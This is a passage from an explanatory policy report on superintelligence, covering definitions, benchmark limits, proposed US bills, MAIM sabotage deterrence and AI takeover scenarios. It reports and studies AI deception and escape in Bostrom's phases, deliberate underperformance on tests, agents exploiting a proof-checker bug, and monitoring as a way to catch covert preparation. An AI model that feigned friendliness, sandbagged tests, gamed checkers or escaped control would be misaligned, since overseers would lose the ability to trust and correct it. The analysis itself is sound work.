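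If capability doubled every four months, this lag would make the closed models twice as capable. But nobody knows how to convert index points into a ratio of capability, and the lag varies between fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The cybersecurity figure is probably more relevant to governments than the average lag.

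The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* reports that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But researchers often run open models through outside companies, and faults in those services may make the models look worse than they are. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the widely used Artificial Analysis index probably doesn't represent the true frontier well.

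*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses that index, reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, so a short lag in time went with a substantial gap in capability.

The lag also doesn't measure the gap between the two leading companies or countries. Two closed developers might be only weeks apart, and either might have a better model that it hasn't released. The estimate is more useful for predicting when a capability will become available to almost everyone.

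Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations. A four-month lag gives little support to that prediction so far, but it is too early to say it has failed.

### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can easily overcome everyone else's defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this view in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, writing that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He wants the United States to use a clear lead to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits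 on the spread of the technology.

The extinction doctrine predicts similar progress, but the builders lose control of the AI and humanity dies out or permanently loses power, so it hardly matters who was first. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work without giving any country a weapon that defeats all the others. Its supporters range from optimists about economic growth to people who fear mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of wealth. Many experts don't fit neatly into one doctrine.

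The dominance and extinction doctrines differ from the replacement doctrine on how much AI will change the world, and from each other on whether people can control it. Dominance by a country therefore requires both very powerful AI and reliable control. If the chance of the first were 60%, and the chance of the second given the first were also 60%, the chance of both would be 36%. The conditions also conflict, because a faster takeoff gives the leader a bigger advantage but less time to check that its AI is safe.

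### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that believed either the dominance or the extinction doctrine would have a reason to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a policy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is Meta's AI chief. They argue that a country that builds a superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and has its rivals at its mercy if it keeps control. The rivals would prefer to disable the project before either happens, and because each country knows this, none can safely try to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

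They are especially worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. In the earlier formula, a doubling time of four months would fall to 12 days. A rival that started its own recursion four months after the leader would be ten doublings behind, so the leader would be about 1,000 times as capable.

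Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious responses, starting with spying on the project and then secretly spoiling its training runs or corrupting its models. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, physical attacks on them and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

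The first difficulty is detection, because the early signs of an intelligence recursion, unlike an army crossing a border, might look like ordinary research. Pruet and colleagues list as an unresolved question whether AI could make major discoveries in a data centre with little for outsiders to see. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies would take only one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging software Slack. They also suggest that the threat of sabotage would encourage countries to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report whether a project obeys the rules without revealing its secrets. Spying and inspections work best while AI development needs enormous data centres, and inspectors would have a harder job if it came to need much less computing power.

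Governments would also have to agree on a threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services and to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate. But a project can become dangerous by small steps, none of which seems worth a conflict. In the earlier example, the leader went from less than three times as capable as its rival to nine times as capable in eleven days. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that setting thresholds, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date are "wicked problems", which need continual management and have no final solution.

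Attacking a data centre also risks escalation, because a government might mistake the attack for the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this risk by preparing cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles, putting data centres far from cities and keeping AI chips away from reckless regimes. They also point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a victim might never notice a covert attack. That makes retaliation less likely, but it also weakens deterrence, because a developer who thinks the failure was an accident will try again.

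The analysis by Pruet and colleagues helps show when a country would attack. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind has little to gain from striking. If a sudden improvement could give its rival a decisive advantage, it may prefer a war now to subjugation later. Suppose being dominated would be five times as bad for it as fighting. If an attack were certain to stop the rival's project, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of domination exceeded 20%. If attacks worked only half the time, the chance would have to exceed 40%. So under MAIM, threats are most credible when war is most tempting. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to strike if it believes it has time to respond in other ways, which is a reason to share reliable information about AI progress.

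Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for transparency and verification, and don't intend it to last for decades. It could gain that time even if it didn't always work, since a government that thought sabotage was only fairly likely might still hesitate to spend hundreds of billions on a project that rivals could ruin.

### How the definition changes the answer

Whether the first builder would dominate depends on what it has built.

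| Definition | What follows for the first builder |
|---|---|
| Better than humans in nearly every field | A great advantage over countries without advanced AI, but perhaps a small one over a rival a few months behind |
| Google DeepMind's bar for ASI | Much the same, because the experts it must beat have only the technology of 2010 |
| One of Bostrom's superpowers | More than the rest of civilisation combined in one area, which may or may not lead to power in others |
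| Strategically superhuman agent | An advantage over the best human groups, though perhaps not over all of them acting together |
| Transformative AI | Nothing certain, since Britain industrialised first and never ruled the world |
| Drexler's AI services | Little advantage if rivals can rent the same services |

Suppose a company has System X for four months before a rival builds the same thing. In that time, copies of the system can do over three million years of expert work in software and mathematics, if the work divides well. They might find security flaws in most of the world's important software, or speed up AI research enough to turn the four-month lead into a much larger one. But they would still need people and factories to build undersea sensors or missile defences.

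The owner's other resources would matter a great deal. A small company would still depend on its electricity supplier and its government, either of which could shut System X down, whereas a major power would already have an army and an intelligence service to use alongside it.

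## Whether the threshold can be recognised and written into law

A government that wanted to shut System X down would first need a rule on which AI systems are too dangerous to run. Officials can enforce such a rule only if it is based on something they can observe, preferably before the system is in use. Most definitions of superintelligence don't help, because they depend on comparisons with people that nobody can carry out.

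### When the answer key runs out

Researchers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with those of experts, which works as long as the experts know more than the system. Suppose experts wrote the answer key for a hard medical exam and got 5% of it wrong. A system that shared all their mistakes would score 100%, while one that was always right would score 95%. If researchers reviewed the questions where the better system disagreed with the key, they would have to decide which was wrong without a reliable set of answers to check against. This evaluation problem gets worse as systems improve.

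Comparing a system directly with people is no easier. Testing it on a single problem against Google DeepMind's threshold for ASI would require hiring perhaps 30,000 experts for ten years. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost $60 billion.

Researchers can measure some superhuman abilities without an answer key. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found. Chess programs can play one another, so researchers could still measure their improvement after people could no longer beat them. Long-term planning has no equivalent check, because a ten-year plan takes ten years to test.

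METR reached a different limit in May 2026, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It measures the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If an agent succeeds at most of even the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate that length beyond the range of the test. Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. If three experts each spent a working month on each of 50 new tasks, that would take about 12 years of full-time work in total. Meanwhile, if the length of task that agents can manage doubled every four months, it would go from 16 hours to a working month in about 13 months, so the new test could be out of date soon after METR finished it.

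Other tests are also becoming too easy. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that AI systems had improved faster in recent years and saturated many benchmarks, meaning they scored close to the maximum. A saturated test can't distinguish a system that barely passes from one that could do far harder work.

### Two scores on one day

Even a test that leaves plenty of room for higher scores can produce two very different results for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model each situation, passes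 on its moves and helps determine what it remembers. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

Both scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the higher one is closer to what a customer with good software could get from the model. For safety, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model would use the best software available. If a law set the threshold at 80%, the same model would be legal or illegal depending on which harness the tester used.

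A law would also change what developers want from a test. A company selling a model has an incentive to find the harness that gives 99.9%. If that score meant a ban, the company would prefer 62.7%, and it could get that score without lying, by not writing a better harness. An AI system that understood what the test was for might also do badly on purpose.

Strong systems can also get scores they haven't earned, as the agents at the simulated mathematics conference did by exploiting a bug in the proof checker. Examiners can fix such a bug once they notice it, but a more capable system would presumably find bugs that are harder to notice.

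One solution is to keep the test secret, so that developers can't train their models on it. A US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does this. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which models count as "frontier" models under a voluntary scheme. Developers can ask in advance whether an unfinished model is likely to count. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding faults in the benchmark.

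### Definitions written for public decisions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from AI, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's conditions for lifting the ban, which are "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't say who would judge whether a project is aiming at superintelligence or how many scientists make a consensus. A petition can normally leave these questions open because it only has to show that many people agree on a direction, but a court would need an answer to both.

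The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets a numerical threshold instead. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, an "advanced" AI system is one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test these systems for dangerous behaviour, and companies that didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence by features that include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. But a system doesn't have to meet that definition to need testing, so the department could start work before settling what superintelligence means.

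Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 and introduced bills to ban superintelligence outright. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two definitions. The first is that it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

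With the words "match or exceed", a ban on superintelligence would also ban AGI, meaning a system that only matches people. If "human" means an ordinary person, prosecutors could argue that AI systems already on sale are illegal. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the definition differently, as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity. Under that wording, the ban would start much later. Developers would need to know which wording applied, because a person who recklessly breached certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

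Besides banning superintelligence, the House bill would pause the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust that number every year. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

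Both bills are still in committee, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The bills' chances have improved since the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto.

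MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 relies even more heavily on computing power. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track AI chips to verify compliance. The limit is a tenth of the House bill's threshold and a hundredth of Hawley and Blumenthal's. Nobody would have to show that a system was superintelligent, because the limit is meant to stop developers well before they could build superintelligence.

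### The US government renames AI

While Congress was considering how to ban superintelligence, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use almost the same name for all AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires them to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters and reports and on their websites, as far as the law permits. Trump signed the executive order a week after he told the UN General Assembly, on 22 September 2026, that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the order's full text.

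For now, the executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition covers spam filters and the software that recommends films.

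The order changes less than the president's remarks suggest. On 8 October, Trump wrote that the White House considers people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". But *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an article by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order doesn't change any statute, imposes no obligations on private companies and has no penalties. Only Congress can change the legal definition.

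The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, but the order doesn't require publication, so Kratsios may have delivered one privately. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) that Trump wrote on 28 November that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. He didn't explain who would have to use it. The commission regulates what companies tell investors, so the requirement might apply to company reports.

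A new definition could again separate super intelligence from ordinary AI, but the instructions for drafting it make this unlikely. Kratsios must propose wording that reflects the capabilities in the order's opening section, which describes "today's frontier systems" and how they amplify human ingenuity. Even a narrower definition would therefore probably include products already on sale.

If "superintelligence" comes to mean all AI, people lose the short name for a system that far outperforms humans. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* also warns that people will confuse the government's term with the scientists' one. A minister who promised to prevent superintelligence would seem to be promising to ban all AI, including spam filters. A company could truthfully tell an American agency that it had sold super intelligence for years without any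 disaster, which would make a warning about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense sound foolish. Lawyers can avoid the confusion by defining the word in each document, as the sponsors of the ban have done, but most voters and journalists don't read definitions.

A politician who has spent a year saying "super intelligence" might take the subject more seriously than one who thinks of AI as a gadget. But the order's stated purpose is to convey "promise" and "limitless opportunities", so it doesn't encourage people to think about the danger.

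### Overall capability, dangerous abilities and computing power

Lawmakers who avoid the word "superintelligence" still have to choose what triggers a restriction. Overall capability most closely matches what people fear, since a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything could probably get around most obstacles. But officials can't measure capability near the threshold, and a developer can't be sure before training whether a new model will cross it. A criminal law has to make clear in advance what it forbids, and American courts sometimes strike down laws too vague to do so.

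Tests for specific dangerous abilities are more practical than tests for superintelligence in general. An examiner can put a model in a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. The results also help show which safeguards are needed. A model that is good at hacking calls for stronger cybersecurity, and one that can design pathogens calls for checks on DNA orders. These tests can also identify a system that is dangerous in one area but too weak in others to ever meet a broad definition.

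But the list has to be right, and the sponsors' list of precursor characteristics shows how hard that is. Taken literally, it covers any model that can play poker, because bluffing is a way of deceiving humans, and any programming agent that edits its own settings file, because that counts as modifying its own functions. The department would have to ban products that nobody is worried about. If it read the list loosely instead, companies would argue over every case. The list may also omit dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of. And good test results can exaggerate the danger. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models that did well on biology tests gave novices little measurable help.

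Computing power is much easier to check, and a developer knows the figure before training starts. If about 40% of an AI chip's 10¹⁵ operations a second go into useful training work, 10,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations and nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶. That many chips are hard to hide because they need about as much electricity as a small town.

But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a system can do, and it becomes less accurate every year as algorithms improve. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, or six times by a newer estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would need only 10²⁵ in about two years at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall well below Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold.

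A fixed threshold on training computation covers more and more companies, many of them far behind the leaders, while it misses efficient new models that match what the leaders can do now. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that uses a tenth as much as the leaders would reach their present level in about 20 months.

The yearly adjustment in the House bill could fix the first problem, but only if the secretary lowered the threshold. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, it would have to fall from 10²⁵ operations to about 10²⁴ in two years, which is where MIRI wants to start. Companies would push to raise it instead, since by then 10²⁵ operations would be cheap and common. Whether it should fall depends on its purpose. A threshold for requiring safety tests should fall as training becomes more efficient,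 but lowering a threshold for banning systems every year would eventually outlaw models already widely used in offices.

A training threshold also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running. A million copies require no more training than one, but they can do a million times as much work. Lawmakers could set a separate limit on the computing power that a single owner uses to run AI, but most of that computing power serves ordinary customers.

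A law could also regulate what developers do with a system. Lau and colleagues describe a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Good cared about ultraintelligent machines for a closely related reason, that they could design better machines. Auditors could examine a company's records without comparing the system's intelligence with people's. But "little human involvement" would be hard to judge. In a company where every employee uses AI to write code, auditors would have to decide how much a person contributed by approving the result.

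### Which triggers System X sets off

| Trigger | Does System X set it off? |
|---|---|
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (Future of Life Institute) | No, because it is only average at negotiation and long-term planning |
| Surpasses humans across most fields (the ban, as The Standard describes it) | Probably not, since it has only two fields of clear strength |
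| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (the sponsors' summary) | Probably, if matching an average person is enough |
| Can carry out the disempowerment of humanity (the same bill) | Nobody could safely test this |
| Can modify its own functions (precursor list) | Almost certainly, if its owners give it access to its own code |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Depends on how efficiently its owners trained it |
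| Helps build new models with little human involvement (FRONTIER Act, as Trahan may revise it) | Yes, once its owners use it that way |
| "Super Intelligence" under the executive order | Yes, like a spam filter |

Suppose System X's owners trained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The House bill would have stopped them from starting, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill wouldn't even have required a test of the same system.

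If the House bill stopped System X unnecessarily, the world would lose millions of years of expert work in software and mathematics for every year of delay. Developers might move to a country with weaker rules, and if many harmless systems set off the same alarm, officials would learn to ignore it. The government could end an unnecessary pause whenever it learned more, but it might not be able to make up for acting too late. Once thieves had copied System X or its owners had published it, a ban would mainly affect people who obeyed the law.

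How sure a government should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose failing to stop a dangerous system would do 100 times as much harm as a needless ban. A ban is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds about 1%. If the ratio is only 10, the chance has to exceed about 9%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and people who expect human extinction will estimate a far higher one than people who expect another useful technology.

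They might still agree about inspections, which are much less burdensome. If an inspection has a burden of 0.01 and reliably finds the danger in time, it is worthwhile even when the chance of danger is one in 10,000. So a low computing threshold makes more sense as a reason to inspect a system than to ban it, and the inspection results can then justify stronger measures. For System X, inspectors would probably find the hacking ability within days. They would have more trouble finding out what a million copies could do together, because a test that ran all the copies with real money and real access would itself create the danger they were looking for.

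## Takeover scenarios and the questions that may come before them

When it would be dangerous to test what an AI system might do, people have to reason about it instead. They usually write a takeover scenario, a step-by-step account of how AI systems might seize control from humans. Critics object that any such scenario is improbable, and defenders reply that people can predict the outcome without predicting the steps.

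### Bostrom's four phases

*Superintelligence 8* summarises the four phases of an AI takeover described in Bostrom's 2014 book. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that increasingly helps them improve it. In the second, the AI does most of this work and becomes far more capable, perhaps gaining any of the six superpowers it lacked. In the third, it secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control. In the last, it no longer needs to hide, so it carries out the plan openly and may begin by killing the people who could oppose it.

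Bostrom's main claim is that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, and that people can predict this even if they know nothing about "the detailed means" it would use (quoted in a reader's notes on the chapter).

He attached two conditions to this claim. The superintelligence must have no intellectual peers, and people must have failed to arrange effective safety measures in advance. A system with equally capable rivals might have to bargain with them, and one whose developers caught it in the second phase would never reach the fourth. The AI's choice of weapons at the end may not matter, but the earlier phases matter a great deal because they determine whether the two conditions hold. For example, developers who record everything an AI does are more likely to notice secret preparations than developers who let its copies message one another freely.

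The conclusion also depends on whether more resources would help the AI achieve its goals. Bostrom thinks they would for most goals, since even an AI with a modest task could use extra computers to make sure it had finished. But this isn't true of every goal, and developers have some influence over a system's goals.

### The chess argument

An amateur playing Garry Kasparov can be confident of losing without knowing which moves Kasparov will make. Anyone who could predict all his moves would play as well as he does. Yudkowsky has long used this example to explain why people might expect to lose to a superintelligence without being able to say how. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect extinction generally reason this way. They think it's impossible to predict each step an uncontrolled superintelligence would take, but they still predict that humanity wouldn't survive.

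The argument works for chess because the players want incompatible results, one is much stronger, and they start with the same pieces. Each of these conditions could fail for AI.

The comparison with chess holds only if the AI and people are in conflict, and an AI that wants nothing people would refuse is not in conflict with them. Skill must also affect the result, as it does in chess but not in roulette. Chess has only two sides, while a conflict over AI might involve several AI systems, some of them helping people.

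The gap also has to be large enough. In chess ratings, a player who is *d* points stronger has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess player rated 50 points above an opponent has an expected score of 57%, which rises to 76% with a lead of 200 points and 99% with a lead of 800. Knowing only that one player is stronger therefore doesn't justify much confidence that they will win. Chess ratings are calculated from past games, and humanity has never played a superintelligence, so anyone who uses the argument has to estimate the gap from tests of other abilities. Weinstein-Raun's definition avoids this problem because it requires a strategically superhuman agent to beat the best human groups, but it is then difficult to establish whether a particular system meets the definition.

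An AI's chances also depend on what it starts with. A version of the chess program Leela trained to play without its queen regularly beats strong amateurs in fast games, so skill can make up for a large disadvantage. But no program can win with only a king, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. An AI on an isolated computer, with no money and nobody willing to help it, is in roughly that position. A king and one pawn can win, because a pawn that crosses the board can become a queen. Similarly, one stolen password might be enough for an AI to start gaining other resources.

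The publisher's description of Bostrom's book points out that humans have the advantage of making the first move. This advantage is larger than it is in chess, because developers decide what access an AI system gets. A company gives up some of it each time it connects an AI system to its bank account or servers.

Chess leaves out an advantage a superintelligence might have. Both players know all the legal moves, whereas in real life a stronger opponent may find a move nobody else knew was possible, such as breaking in through an undiscovered software flaw. Chess also leaves out a disadvantage, which is that a superintelligence might have to run experiments to learn how the world works, while a chess player already knows how the pieces move.

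The chess argument refutes the objection that an AI couldn't win if nobody can explain how it would. But it doesn't show that there will be a contest, that the gap in ability will be large enough, or that the AI will start with enough resources to win.

### Multiplying and adding probabilities

Critics of takeover stories can point out that a story with five steps, each with a 50% chance, has only about a 3% chance overall (0.5⁵). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI threats, includes a story of this kind. In it, an AI system earns its company's trust by making research breakthroughs, gathers resources and influence, and attempts a takeover once it is confident of winning. According to the study, this particular scenario "on its own seems quite unlikely".

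Detail makes a story more persuasive but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one.

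But multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. An AI that has already deceived its developers for a year has shown some of the skill it needs for the next step. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the four later steps then has a 90% chance, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33%.

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI shows how sensitive a product of probabilities is to its inputs. He gave six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would give 12%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

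The critics' calculation also covers only one route to takeover, and there may be many. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) makes this argument in detail. He separates the ways an AI might become powerful from the ways it might gain freedom to act. For example, an AI might escape, or its owners might release it because they expect to make money. Showing that escape is impossible would therefore rule out only some of the routes. Sotala also argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage.

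The 40% figure is too high if the routes share a requirement. Suppose every route needs an AI whose goals conflict with people's, and the chance of that is 30%. If each route has a 5% chance once such an AI exists, the total is 0.3 × 40%, or 12%. But if 5% is each route's overall chance, each has a one-in-six chance once the AI exists, and the total is 25%. So two people can both say "5% per route" and not notice that their totals differ by a factor of two.

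Addressing a shared requirement can also reduce the risk more than blocking a single route. Reducing the chance of conflicting goals from 30% to 15% would halve the total from 12% to 6%, while completely blocking one of the ten routes would reduce the total only to about 11%. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) organises such reasoning as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures cause an accident. The model also includes measures that might prevent each failure.

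None of this arithmetic supplies the probabilities. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Goertzel complained that people discuss worst-case arguments as if they showed that a disaster was likely, when they show only that it is possible. The complaint applies to a list of ten routes as much as to one story. It also applies to the critics, because nobody has evidence that each step has a 50% chance either.

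### What scenarios are good for

The most influential recent scenario is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they started from the AI systems of the time and repeatedly asked what would happen next. In their story, an American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can improve AI, and Chinese spies steal its best model. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI becomes better than the best human programmers at building AI systems, and progress soon becomes too fast for people to follow. A later model then shows signs of pursuing its own goals. If the company's leaders shut it down, China might win, but if they continue, humanity might lose control of AI.

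In one of the scenario's two endings, the company continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of the AI, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. So even the better ending leaves open who should control a superintelligence.

Because AI 2027 gives dates and numbers, people can check it. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo had already moved his own forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025.

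That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, but it covers only the beginning of the story. The programmers' predictions about benchmarks could all come true without any model developing goals of its own. The story includes nothing like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of AI agents and would have seemed far-fetched to many readers in 2025.

In an April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it would be serious and preparing would take years. A bare forecast is less useful, because a minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any available policy would change that. It would be better to ask how the chance differs with and without an inspection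 agreement.

The review also separates policies that make sense in many futures from those that depend on when transformative AI arrives. Governments need people who can evaluate AI systems whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI could arrive soon.

A scenario can also show when to act. *AI Emergency Preparedness* concludes from its scenario that the best time to intervene is before an AI research assistant starts an intelligence explosion, so it concentrates on detecting that point. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) looks more generally for the conditions that separate several futures. Designers' ability to limit AI systems' tendency to acquire resources may determine whether one AI dominates or several compete. Either outcome may depend on AI being able to perceive, judge and act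 without human instructions. Researchers can study both conditions now, without deciding which scenario is most likely.

Scenarios can also describe success. In *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), Alexander presents a sequel to AI 2027 in which the US government realises it can't control AI development while the race continues, and sets up a joint regulatory regime with China. He invites readers to ask whether other people's plans are as good. A story like this makes it easier to see who would have to agree to what, and when.

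Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips but became a target that companies had to meet to keep up. AI 2027 might encourage governments to cooperate, or it might persuade them that they are in a race they must win. Someone grading the forecast later couldn't fully separate its accuracy from its influence on events.

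### The case for putting takeover first

A strong reason to consider takeover first is that it might be impossible to undo. A government can change a bad tax on AI companies after the next election. But Amadori and colleagues report that people who fear extinction think that once a superintelligence with bad goals is running, nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change those goals.

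Takeover would also make most of the other questions irrelevant. A fair plan for sharing the profits from AI is of little use if an AI is going to take them all. If people instead build a superintelligence that reliably helps them, they can ask it how to share the profits. On this view, researchers should spend their time making the first superintelligence safe and leave the rest for later.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues against leaving every issue other than takeover for later. They expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into a decade, while human institutions speed up much less. If events had moved ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

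AI takeover is only one of the challenges the paper lists. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, also mentions in its summary takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and new weapons such as drone swarms. The paper's other challenges include the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of space, and the possibility that some group will make its values permanent.

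MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can postpone some of these problems until a superintelligence can help, but not those that arrive before one exists. For example, moderately capable AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Other problems may arrive later but have to be solved early. Countries might agree to share control of AI while none of them knows who will lead, but once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree. Early decisions also set precedents. If companies spend ten years treating AI systems as ordinary property, it may be hard to grant the systems any rights afterwards, even if people conclude that the systems can suffer.

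This reply shows that some of the other problems also have deadlines and that solving the takeover problem wouldn't automatically solve them, but it doesn't show that takeover is less important.

### When people do the taking over

A superintelligence that obeys its owners perfectly would prevent an AI takeover in Bostrom's sense, but it could make a takeover by humans easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that somebody who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, the leader would no longer need these people to cooperate.

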